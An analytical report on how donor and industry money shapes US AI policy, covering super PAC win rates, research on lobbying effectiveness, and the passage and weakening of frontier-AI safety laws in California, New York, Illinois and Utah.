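Bloomberg's two figures add up to at least $117 million, well above the $79 million in White's tracker. A network's own total may include state races, such as the more than $2 million Leading the Future spent on Byron Donalds's campaign for governor of Florida. It may also include transfers to other committees, such as the $3 million Public First gave to one supporting Scott Wiener in California. These differences probably explain part of the gap.

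White's combined figures look much worse for the industries than Bloomberg's win rate. In the twelve competitive races with a result by 4 November, AI and cryptocurrency super PACs spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. But most of the losing money was probably spent on one race. The cryptocurrency industry spent $64 million trying to defeat Sherrod Brown in Ohio, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*, and he won. White's figures are therefore weak evidence about AI money in particular.

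### Why a high win rate can mean little

The effect of election spending is the difference it makes to a candidate's chances:

**effect = chance of winning with the money − chance of winning without it**

A network can have a high win rate even if its money changes no results. Suppose it backs 38 candidates who would each have a 98 percent chance of winning without its help, and ten who would each have a 40 percent chance. It could expect about 41 winners out of 48 (38 × 0.98 + 10 × 0.40) without affecting any race. Leading the Future's record looks much like this because it spent most of its general-election money on safe seats. By late October, only 5 percent of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general-election races, according to Sledge.

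Public First's lower win rate doesn't prove that it took more risks or had less influence. If a group backed candidates in 17 independent, evenly matched races, there would be about a 31 percent chance that ten or more would win. Public First's races weren't all evenly matched, and they weren't independent because a national swing affects many candidates at once.

In 2026 that swing strongly favoured Democrats. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and voters were also angry about living costs and the war in Iran. Both networks backed Republicans who lost close races. Two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Republican Senator Darline Graham in South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points, and she lost to Democrat Annie Andrews. Carson told Politico that Graham's defeat showed that "being pro-data center can't help you" (Miller, Dahlkamp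 and Wendler, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, 2026). But Democrats also won Mississippi, where Trump's margin had been 20 points and their candidate campaigned on living costs and healthcare. The swing alone could have defeated Graham, even without anger at AI.

A win rate also gives every race the same weight. Graham's $4.8 million defeat counts as one loss, and Florida Democrat Jared Moskowitz's primary, on which Leading the Future spent just over $300,000, counts as one win. White's *Election results* shows the same problem in primaries, where AI and cryptocurrency super PACs got the result they wanted in 80 of 88 seats but spent 28 percent of their money on the losing side.

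The money is more likely to have mattered in primaries, where fewer people vote and, in safe seats, the winner usually goes on to Congress. A Public First super PAC spent more than $1.6 million helping Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina against a progressive challenger. Bloomberg called her victory narrow, while Politico wrote that she "sailed" through. If it was narrow, the spending could have been decisive, but proving that would require estimating how she would have done without it.

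Winning candidates do not always do what their donors want. Donalds endorsed state AI regulations that Leading the Future's funders opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who was among the candidates the network supported most heavily, called for federal guardrails after winning. Public First's successful candidates have clearer records. Wiener and Manny Rutinel, a former Colorado legislator, both wrote major state AI laws before entering Congress, but their wins do not show that they needed Public First's help.

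### Deterring legislators who are not on the ballot

Election spending can also influence legislators whom no network has attacked. If a senator sees $8 million spent against a politician who wrote an AI law, she may decide not to write one herself. Win rates would not measure this effect. It could even grow when a network loses a race, if other politicians want to avoid a similar fight.

Some new donors entered politics because they feared that politicians would be deterred from speaking out. One of them, Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund and is active in New York's effective altruism community, told Curi that politicians might feel unable to speak against a "very deep-pocketed and ruthless political entity". Public First tries to protect them, and Carson promised that "no elected official will stand alone" in supporting AI safeguards. The $15 million for Bores made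 that promise believable, but his defeat showed that such support doesn't guarantee a win. Both networks also largely stayed out of general elections, where a legislator in a competitive district might need the help most.

There is little direct evidence of how many legislators have changed their behaviour. A good test would compare what legislators said, sponsored and voted for before and after the Bores primary. It would also need to separate fear of the networks from voters' growing hostility to AI, which pushed them in the opposite direction. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, thinks members of Congress now fear voters on this issue much more than they fear pro-AI spending. Many Democrats won while campaigning against technology companies, which supports his view, though most of them did not face an expensive attack from Leading the Future.

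Even weak deterrence may help opponents of regulation, because blocking a bill is easier than passing one. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said after the election that AI regulation would need 60 votes in the Senate. Democrats won at least 55 seats, so they will probably need some Republican support. The network can therefore achieve much of what it wants if 41 senators prefer to avoid the issue, including senators whose campaigns it never helped.

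## What lobbying research says money can change

In Congress, blocking a bill is easier than passing one on almost every subject, including AI. Researchers who followed a large number of policy disputes found that existing policy usually survives, and that knowing which side has more money helps little in predicting the result.

### Ninety-eight issues over four years

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2008; published as a book in 2009) examines ordinary lobbying rather than the famous victories and scandals that most writing about lobbyists concentrates on. The researchers picked organisations at random from federal lobbying reports, giving the most active ones a higher chance of selection, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the issue they had worked on most recently. This produced 98 issues, from permanent trade relations with China to payments for social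 workers in nursing homes. The researchers interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002 and followed each issue for about four years.

The study counted everyone who wanted the same outcome as one "side", whether or not they worked together. Most issues had two sides, one asking for a change and one defending existing policy. After four years, policy had not changed on about six in ten issues. When it did change, it usually changed a lot.

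The researchers then checked how often the side with more of a given resource got what it wanted:

| Resource | How often the side with more of it won |
|---|---|
| Allies in mid-level government posts, such as committee chairs | 56% |
| Former officials working as lobbyists | 55% |
| Members | 53% |
| Lobbying spending | 52% |
| Campaign contributions | 47% |
| Allies in the White House or party leadership | 45% |

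None of these results is statistically distinguishable from a coin toss. Across all the sides, the correlation between lobbying spending and success was at most 0.10, so spending accounted for at most about 1 percent of the variation in success (0.10 squared). The synopsis of the published *Lobbying and Policy Change* puts the share for resources of all kinds at less than 5 percent. Success had a weak but statistically significant correlation with having mid-level allies, which fits Hall and Deardorff's view that lobbyists work mainly through legislators who already agree with them.

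One of the 98 issues was a 3 percent federal tax on phone bills, which dated from the Spanish-American War. Telephone companies began campaigning to abolish it in 1999. They had well-connected lobbyists, consumer groups as allies and no organised opponents, and the House passed their bill with only two votes against. But the Senate had other priorities, and by the next session the budget surplus that had made the tax cut affordable was gone.

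### Why the richer side doesn't win more often

When one side of a policy dispute looks likely to win, its opponents spend more, so the two sides tend to have similar resources. Baumgartner and colleagues found a correlation of 0.44 between the two sides' resources on issues where policy stayed the same, and 0.40 where it changed. Michael Cohen's gift to Public First's super PACs, meant to counteract the AI industry's spending, is a recent example of this opposing spending.

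Rich and poor organisations also lobby on the same side. Drug companies and AIDS activists, who usually fight over drug prices, lobbied together for federal money to buy AIDS drugs. Each company contributed $5,000 and each activist group $500. Everyone on a side gets the same result, so a company's wealth is a weak predictor of whether it will win.

On only 19 of the 98 issues did one side have far more resources than the other. Defenders of existing policy had the advantage on seven of these and won six. Challengers had it on twelve, and policy changed on five, about the same rate as across all 98 issues. These numbers are small, but a statistical model also found that resources helped defenders. With other factors held constant, a defending side at the 20th percentile in relative resources had a 76 percent chance of preserving the policy for two years, compared with 94 percent at the 80th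 percentile. The effect was weaker after four years. The president's position mattered more than resources, and the defenders' chance fell from 88 to 29 percent when the administration wanted a change.

Donor-funded groups that ask for new duties on AI companies are trying to change existing policy, and extra money seems to have helped least in that position. In 2025, when Congress considered freezing state AI laws, these groups were defending existing policy, and they and their allies won. A donor's dollar may therefore do more to protect a state law than to pass a federal one, unless the White House is pushing for the change.

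The weak correlations don't prove that money has no effect. Lobbyists spend most on the hardest fights, which can hide the effect of their spending, just as medicine can look ineffective if the sickest patients get most of it. Existing policy may also reflect wealthy groups' earlier victories. The data also predate super PACs.

Money can affect which issues legislators consider. The Cato Institute's review of the book points out that money guarantees a group a place in the debate even if it doesn't bring victory, and that the problems of the poor were missing from Congress's agenda. For AI safety, this effect may matter more than any effect on who wins. Almost nobody was funding work on the risks of advanced AI in 2015, and donors have since paid for the people who put the subject in front of legislators.

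### Whose preferences policy follows

In a 2014 study, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared US government policy with the opinions of people at the middle and the 90th percentile of the income distribution, and with the positions of major interest groups. Their data covered 1,779 issues between 1981 and 2002, according to The Journalist's Resource. They concluded that economic elites and business groups have substantial independent influence on policy, while average citizens and mass-membership groups have "little or no independent influence".

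Bashir (2015) challenged the statistical analysis behind this conclusion. Any such analysis is difficult, partly because rich and average Americans want the same thing on most issues. If they agree on 90 issues out of 100, researchers can use only the other ten to tell whose opinion mattered, and small errors in measuring opinion on those ten could lead them to credit the wrong group. The finding that ordinary people have no influence is much less certain than the finding that business groups have some.

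The two studies can be reconciled because Gilens and Page compared types of groups, while Baumgartner and colleagues compared richer and poorer sides in the same dispute. Businesses can do well overall even if the biggest spender doesn't win every dispute, and Baumgartner's team found a very small advantage for businesses of any size.

Neither study measured the influence of individual billionaires. Someone at the 90th income percentile is a well-paid professional with far less money than a donor who co-founded Facebook. Donor-funded AI safety groups also do not fit neatly into Gilens and Page's categories, because most are neither business lobbies nor mass-membership organisations. But if Gilens and Page are even partly right, polls showing that voters want AI regulation will do little to get it passed.

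### Foundations and legal change

American foundations helped the conservative legal movement change the law, but it took decades. *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* (2008), by the political scientist Steven Teles, tells the history. In the 1970s, conservative donors and businesses paid for law firms to fight regulation in court, with disappointing results. Donors later did better with slower investments in the economic analysis of law at universities, new law firms that depended less on business, and the Federalist Society, which connects conservative law students with lawyers and judges. Fellowships like Horizon's are more like these later investments than like a campaign for one bill.

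In 2011 Teles and Mark Schmitt, a former foundation official, advised donors in the Stanford Social Innovation Review to try "spread betting", or funding many organisations and strategies at once because nobody knows in advance which will work. They compared the American campaigns for health care reform and for a cap-and-trade law to limit carbon emissions, both of which had years of preparation, a lot of money and a detailed plan. Congress passed health care reform in 2010, but the climate bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt thought the difference might have been mostly luck, in which case a donor who copied the health campaign's methods could be copying something that had not mattered.

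They also warned that advocates have strong reasons to exaggerate their own importance, and that one group's work often benefits another. A magazine that trains young writers may look unsuccessful because they keep leaving, even though they are taking their skills to larger organisations. The two authors advised donors to judge all their grants together over the longest possible period, and to judge an organisation by how well it adapts instead of by one campaign. They also wanted donors to keep watching after a law passed, since airline deregulation lasted but the 1986 tax reform was undone over the following years.

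This advice to spread bets has a weakness, because donors can explain away any failure as part of the portfolio and use one victory to justify everything else. Other contributors to the Stanford Social Innovation Review believed that evaluators could be more rigorous. The Review's *Assessing Advocacy* listed nine conditions for judging a project, including good timing and effective champions. These can help a funder choose between applicants, but they can't show afterwards that a grant caused a law.

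### What companies and safety groups report spending

AI companies report far more federal lobbying than donor-funded safety groups do. The company figures below come from Quartz (2026) for 2025; Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which relays the Financial Times, for the first half of 2026; and Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) for the third quarter. The group figures come from three websites that compile lobbying data: Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund* (2026), Legis1 and Congress.wiki's *Future of Life Institute*. Longterm Wiki checked its figure but could not verify it.

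| Organisation | Period | Reported federal lobbying | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2025 | $3.1M | Quartz |
| Anthropic | January–September 2026 | $5.64M | Digi.no and Infobae, added together |
| OpenAI | January–September 2026 | $3.75M | Digi.no and Infobae, added together |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | 2025 | About $420,000 | Longterm Wiki |
| Center for AI Policy | December 2023 to early 2025 | $483,720 | Legis1 |
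| Future of Life Institute | All filings to March 2026 | About $450,000 | Congress.wiki |

Anthropic alone reported about seven times as much lobbying spending in 2025 as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The largest technology companies spend even more. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). But *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (Axios, 2025) notes that Meta also lobbies on privacy, trade and digital taxes.

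Broader counts have the same problem. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) reported that lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* found that more than a quarter of federal lobbyists worked on AI that year, though many also worked on other subjects.

POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61 percent more than a year earlier. Infobae's figures for the same companies add up to only $5.79 million, a gap it attributes to different accounting methods.

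Anthropic funds Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, so Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI Action, exaggerated when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Anthropic also reported spending more on lobbying than OpenAI in each of the first three quarters of 2026. Its lobbyists worked on export controls, cybersecurity and safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

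The filings also leave out much of what both sides do. As Baumgartner and colleagues explain, the federal definition of lobbying excludes campaigns that urge citizens to contact Congress, testimony at hearings and formal comments on regulations. The filings don't cover research, fellowships, polls, journalism grants or election spending either. These omissions are large for donors. Coefficient Giving committed $351 million to AI in 2025, more than 800 times what the Center for AI Safety Action Fund reportedly spent on federal lobbying. Much of that money paid for technical research, but some supported people and ideas that influence policy without appearing in lobbying reports.

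Lobbying in state capitals is missing too, although states have passed many of the AI laws that donors care about. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* reported that two safety groups, Encode and the Secure AI Project, hired lobbyists in Nebraska within days of each other. Each state keeps lobbying records under its own rules, so a national total would combine figures that are not fully comparable.

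### Three tests for a claimed success

Spending totals can't show whether a donor-funded group changed the law. A claim that it did is credible only if the group made the proposal before officials adopted it, officials would probably not have adopted it anyway, and it remained an enforceable duty in the final law.

Suppose a donor-funded think tank publishes a report recommending that developers of the largest AI models hire an outside auditor every year. A state later passes a law requiring these audits, and the think tank tells its donors that their money produced the law.

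Dates may be enough to disprove the claim that the audit rule came from the think tank's report. If a state senator circulated a draft with the rule in January and the think tank published its report in March, the senator did not get the idea from the report. Researchers can check the dates using dated drafts, responses to public consultations and interviews with the senator's staff. Comparing the two texts also helps, but similar wording does not prove copying, because both could have borrowed it from an older European rule.

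Suppose the report came out a year before the draft and the senator's staff used it. The think tank may still have made little difference, perhaps because the governor had already promised audits after a serious AI incident and accounting firms were lobbying for the new business. If the law had a 60 percent chance of passing without the think tank and a 70 percent chance with it, the think tank raised the chance by ten percentage points. Nobody can measure those chances exactly, but donors should at least ask for an estimate. The think tank might deserve full credit for a smaller part of the law, such as a ban on auditors owning shares in the companies they audit, if nobody else had asked for it.

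Even if the think tank thought of the audits first and the law would have failed without its help, the audit requirement may end up unenforceable. Legislators might remove the fines in the final week of negotiations and give no agency the power to enforce the rule, so a developer could skip its audit without penalty. Or they might keep the fines, but Congress could override the state law before the first audit is due.

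## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

The American laws that put specific safety duties on frontier developers have come from the states. California started first, and its records make it easier than elsewhere to see which outside groups backed a bill. A California bill's author must be a legislator, but outside sponsors may propose the idea, help draft the bill and gather support. The author decides which changes to accept, and only legislators vote. Official analyses name a bill's sponsors, sometimes under the heading "Source", but not their funders.

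### The sponsors of SB 1047

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) lists three sponsors of Senate Bill 1047: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode (then Encode Justice) and Economic Security California Action. The first two depended on AI safety donors, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

The law addresses catastrophic risk, but at least one sponsor had a different reason for wanting it. Economic Security California Action belongs to the Economic Security Project, which Facebook co-founder Chris Hughes helped start and which campaigns for guaranteed income and against concentrated corporate power. In a statement released by Senator Scott Wiener's office, the California group's director, Teri Olle, presented the bill as a way to hold large technology companies accountable for their "unchecked power".

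In *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (2024), Wiener recalled that he had published a detailed outline in September 2023, five months before he introduced the bill. That was a month before President Biden's executive order on AI, so California did not get the idea of regulating frontier models from the order. The date does not show whether Wiener or the sponsors thought of the bill first.

### What the bill would have required

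The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), as introduced in February 2024, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and others that performed about as well. Before training such a model, a developer had to decide whether it could "reasonably exclude" the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability. A model had such a capability if it would make it much easier to cause mass casualties with a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, or to do at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or if it could do that much damage by committing crimes on its own.

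A developer that could rule this out had to certify its reasons to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, under penalty of perjury. Otherwise it had to protect the model from theft, write a safety protocol with specific tests, and be able to shut down every copy under its control. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, it could not begin training.

By March the bill allowed the attorney general to seek a fine of up to 10 percent of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones. A court could also order a shutdown or award damages to people the model had harmed, but only in response to actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

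### The August amendments and the veto

According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, Meta told lawmakers that the bill would rely on "standards that do not exist" and endanger open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt. Encina Advisors (2024) warned in an economic analysis, published on the California Chamber of Commerce's website, that AI companies could move to cheaper states. Fortune (2024) reported that Representative Nancy Pelosi and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li opposed the bill, while the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton supported it.

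Wiener made large changes on 15 August. Nathan Calvin, who then worked for the Action Fund and later became Encode's general counsel, described them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*:

- The attorney general could seek fines only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.
- Developers had to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harm, a common standard in injury cases, instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that it would not happen.
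- Statements to the state no longer carried the penalty of perjury.
- An existing agency took over the main duties of the Frontier Model Division, which the amendments abolished.
- Anyone who spent less than $10 million on adapting an existing model had no duties under the bill.

The limit on fines was probably the most important concession. The state could not have fined a developer for skipping its safety tests if nothing went wrong. Other changes made the bill stricter by requiring developers to publish their protocols and audit reports, with redactions, and the state to write binding rules for auditors. The bill also kept the shutdown requirement, as Pluribus News clarified in a correction. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that some people thought the amendments had weakened the bill but improved its chances in the Assembly.

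California's Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* page on Kris Yotam's wiki. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also thought it would impose strict standards on a large system's most basic functions, whether or not the system was used in a risky setting.

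Newsom pointed out that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. The same count appears in Encina's analysis on the Chamber of Commerce's site. Encina took it from a *Forbes* list, which the governor's staff could also have used, so the match is poor evidence that the Chamber persuaded him.

In his veto message, Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that "Safety protocols must be adopted". He also credited the bill with having "magnified the conversation" about AI threats. This is unusually direct evidence that the bill influenced the policy agenda, because it comes from the official who vetoed it. SB 1047 still fails the third test for a claimed success, since it never created an enforceable duty.

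### From the expert report to SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to work out a better approach. The group's three leaders included Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047. Its final report, published in June 2025, recommended that developers disclose more about their risks and safeguards, that they report serious incidents, and that the law protect employees who raise concerns. The report did not endorse any bill.

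Wiener already had a smaller bill, SB 53, before the legislature. In July 2025 he rewrote it to include the report's ideas, and MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggested the report may have given him the "green light". Encode and Economic Security California Action also sponsored SB 53, and the Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund as the third sponsor.

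Legislators narrowed the bill again in September. The California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written for the Assembly's final debate, lists the changes. Legislators removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030, reduced the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the annual revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed whistleblower protection for contractors and the attorney general's power to update the definition of a covered developer. Several kinds of incident would now count only if they caused actual harm.

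The result, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), relies mainly on disclosure. A large frontier developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. When the developer releases a new model, it must summarise its risk assessments and say how involved outside evaluators were. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state a confidential summary of any risk assessments for models it uses internally.

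SB 53 requires a developer to follow its own framework but doesn't set a standard for how safe its models must be. Suppose a company's framework requires a test for biological weapons risk before every release. Skipping the test would break the law, even if nobody was harmed. In this respect SB 53 is stricter than the final version of SB 1047. But the company could drop the test from its framework, as long as it published the change and a justification within 30 days. The attorney general would then have much less to enforce, though the public could still criticise the weaker framework.

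The $1 million limit is also small for companies of this size. It equals 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of the smallest company subject to the full duties.

SB 53, which Newsom signed, was if anything more focused on big companies than the bill he had vetoed, because it kept the 10^26 threshold and added the revenue test. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups pointed out that the governor's experts had cautioned against rules based on a developer's size, because a small company can also build a risky model. Newsom's decision to sign SB 53 suggests that the burden on developers mattered more to the outcome than the veto message's objection about size.

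Anthropic supported SB 53 and told legislators that the bill would turn practices it already followed into legal requirements. The trade groups wanted further changes, including at least 60 days for companies to correct a violation before being punished. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025) lists supporters far beyond AI safety groups, including the state's labour federation, the California Democratic Party and Omidyar Network, one of the foundations in the Humanity AI coalition. On this bill, at least, donors concerned with catastrophe were on the same side as donors concerned with present harms.

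The sponsors have a good claim to having put frontier AI on the governor's agenda, but a weaker one to the particular duties he accepted. SB 1047 led directly to the veto and the expert group. The sponsors and Wiener had also proposed safety protocols, incident reports and whistleblower protections before Newsom appointed his experts, so the timing is consistent with their having influenced SB 53. But leading companies had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, and Newsom had said he wanted a law, so California might have adopted similar rules without the sponsors, though probably later. SB 53 clearly passes the third test, because its duties have applied since January 2026 and the attorney general can enforce them in court.

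### New York changes its law after signing it

In New York, a bill's sponsor is the legislator who introduces it, so the state has no equivalent of California's official list of outside sponsors. Assemblyman Alex Bores wrote the RAISE Act, and the legislature passed it in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to change it. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

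New York governors often negotiate such changes, called chapter amendments, before signing a bill. The legislature then passes them as a second law. Hochul signed the RAISE amendments in March 2026, and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) found that the amended law closely followed SB 53 in many respects.

The changes cut the maximum fines by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million after that, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. They also replaced a test based on computing with California's $500 million revenue threshold. Fisher Phillips described the final law as narrower and less punitive than the version legislators passed in June.

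New York's law still goes further than California's in two ways. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California. It also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that oversees the law and can write detailed rules, so the law's requirements could grow without another vote. Charities can try to influence those rules without using up their federal lobbying allowance.

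The RAISE Act is harder to connect to donors than SB 53. Public First's $15 million for Bores came in 2026, after he had written the law, so the money cannot have led to it. Encode and similar groups had been promoting the same kinds of duties in California since 2024, but New York's governor eventually borrowed from a California statute. Copying another state's law requires much less help from a think tank or lobbyist than writing one from scratch.

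### Illinois brings back the audit

Illinois adopted the independent audit requirement that California had dropped. Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. It largely follows the California and New York laws but requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor checks whether the developer is complying. Auditors must have suitable experience and be given access to the materials they need (DLA Piper, 2026).

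WTTW's *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026) reported that New York already required a single audit when a developer became large enough to fall under its law. However, the law firm DLA Piper said the Illinois law was the only AI law in the country that required a third-party audit. DLA Piper is more likely to be right, because amendments had rewritten New York's RAISE Act a few months earlier.

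The bill passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to AnIntent, a blog citing NBC News. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it, while trade groups worried about liability, unclear standards and the effect on open-source work, according to a Particle News summary. Anthropic's representatives attended the signing.

The companies' support makes it difficult to credit donors with the audit rule. Donor-funded groups had asked for audits earlier. The Center for AI Policy wanted Congress to require them, and both of Wiener's bills included them at some stage. But two leading developers supported the bill and nobody in the House voted against it, so it might well have passed without donors' help. The companies had their own reasons to accept the rule, since the audits largely test them against their own published commitments, and similar rules in several states are cheaper to follow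 than conflicting ones.

The enforceability of the audit requirement is also unproven. The disclosure and whistleblower rules start on 1 January 2027, but the safety frameworks and audits start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Congress could override the audit rule before any audit takes place.

Illinois may still affect developers across the country. Its legislators estimated that the three states account for about 40 percent of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026). A developer is unlikely to build a separate, less carefully documented model for the rest of the country.

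### Which demands survived

The table compares SB 1047 with the three laws. "March" marks details from the bill's 20 March 2024 version. The New York and Illinois columns also draw on Morrison Foerster's summary, *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, and Greenberg Traurig's, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | SB 1047 as introduced | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
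|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is regulated** | Developers of models above 10^26 operations or with similar performance | Developers above 10^26; main duties only above $500M revenue | Signed: a test based on computing. Amended: main duties above $500M revenue | Frontier developers; most duties only above $500M revenue |
| **Safety plan** | Protocol before training, unless the developer could rule out hazardous capabilities | Published framework, which the developer must follow | Published framework, which the developer must follow | Framework, from 2028 |
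| **Incident reports** | To a new state office; within 72 hours (March) | Within 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| **Audits** | By third parties "as appropriate" | None | None | Independent and annual, from 2028 |
| **Liability** | Damages for people harmed (March) | No new claim for people harmed; whistleblowers may sue | No private right to sue | Whistleblower protections |
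| **Shutdown duty** | Yes | None | None | None |
| **Maximum fine** | 10% of development cost, then 30% (March) | $1M per violation | Signed: $10M, then $30M. Amended: $1M, then $3M | Civil penalties, with a separate limit for repeat violations |
| **Enforcer** | Attorney general, with a new state office | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Attorney general and emergency agency receive incident reports |
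| **Start date** | None; Newsom vetoed the final bill | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; some duties in 2028 |

Disclosure requirements survived best. All three laws require safety frameworks and incident reports, and California and Illinois also protect whistleblowers. SB 53 also kept SB 1047's plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups, although work on it depends on the legislature funding it.

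None of the laws kept the demands that would have given the state the most power over a model. Developers don't have to show that a model is safe before training it or build in a shutdown switch, and fines no longer rise with the cost of the model. Wiener and the sponsors accepted some of these losses to get a bill passed, which doesn't show that the sponsors had changed their minds about what would be safe. Any donor who funded advocacy in 2024 to get a legal power to stop dangerous training has not obtained it.

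### Independent verifiers and auditors

Two other California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, dealt with who should check developers' safety claims. The 2025 version of SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, would have had the state approve private organisations to certify AI models. A developer whose model was certified would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over harm the model caused. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and follow rules of conduct. The main difference from the Illinois law is that neither bill would have required developers to hire an auditor.

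The idea behind SB 813 is older than the bill. In 2019 Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed "regulatory markets", in which governments license private regulators and AI companies choose among them. Fathom, a non-profit, has promoted a similar model of independent verification. One of its fellows, Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, described how it could work:

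1. The government authorises several private bodies and supervises them.
2. A developer may choose one of the bodies, which checks whether the developer meets a high standard of care.
3. A developer that passes gains protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models.
4. The bodies compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking.

Ball argues that a single government regulator would adapt too slowly to such a fast-changing technology. He also doubts that a law should define its scope by training compute. Developers can improve models after the main training run, so a compute threshold may miss a model that is clearly among the best. He would regulate the company as a whole, including its research practices and the models it uses internally.

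Competition could also weaken the checks if developers pay the bodies and can choose among them, because each body would then have an incentive to be the least demanding. Credit-rating agencies had the same problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own products. Ball recognises the danger of a "race to the bottom" and includes safeguards against it. Those safeguards would have to be strong, because a body that approved an unsafe developer would also be protecting it from legal claims by some of the people it had harmed.

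The proposal belongs to a different political tradition from SB 1047, though the people involved knew one another. Ball was also a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, and his acknowledgements thank Clark, Nathan Calvin and three people from Fathom. He names no donors to Fathom, so it is unclear from his paper whether philanthropists or AI companies paid for the work. His thanking Clark for helpful conversations does not mean that Anthropic supported a bill. Until Fathom's sources of income are clear, it would be a mistake to count SB 813 as either a donors' project or an industry one.

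Neither bill had given California an audit requirement by July 2026, when DLA Piper called the Illinois law the only one of its kind. The idea had spread by then. Virginia had passed SB 384, which told officials to study whether independent verification organisations would work. The draft Great American AI Act went further than Ball's voluntary proposal and would have required large developers to use federally licensed verifiers. On the first test, supporters of private verification can show that they proposed it before these officials took it up. It does not yet pass the third test, because a study and a discussion draft impose no duty on developers.

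### Utah's failed bill

Utah's HB 286, written by State Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican who used to work at Google, would have extended the same kind of law to a Republican state. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill used the 10^26 threshold and the $500 million revenue test, and gave developers 15 days to report safety incidents. It would also have let whistleblowers sue and required child protection plans for chatbots that had at least a million monthly users and that minors could be expected to use.

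A House committee approved HB 286 with no votes against. On 12 February 2026, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to the Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill then died in the Senate.

The order of events suggests that the letter mattered, although Utah senators may have had their own objections. It also fits Baumgartner and colleagues' finding that the president's position influenced policy disputes in Congress more than either side's resources did. HB 286 was not much stricter than SB 53 on catastrophic risk, so weakening it to California's level would probably not have persuaded the White House to accept it.

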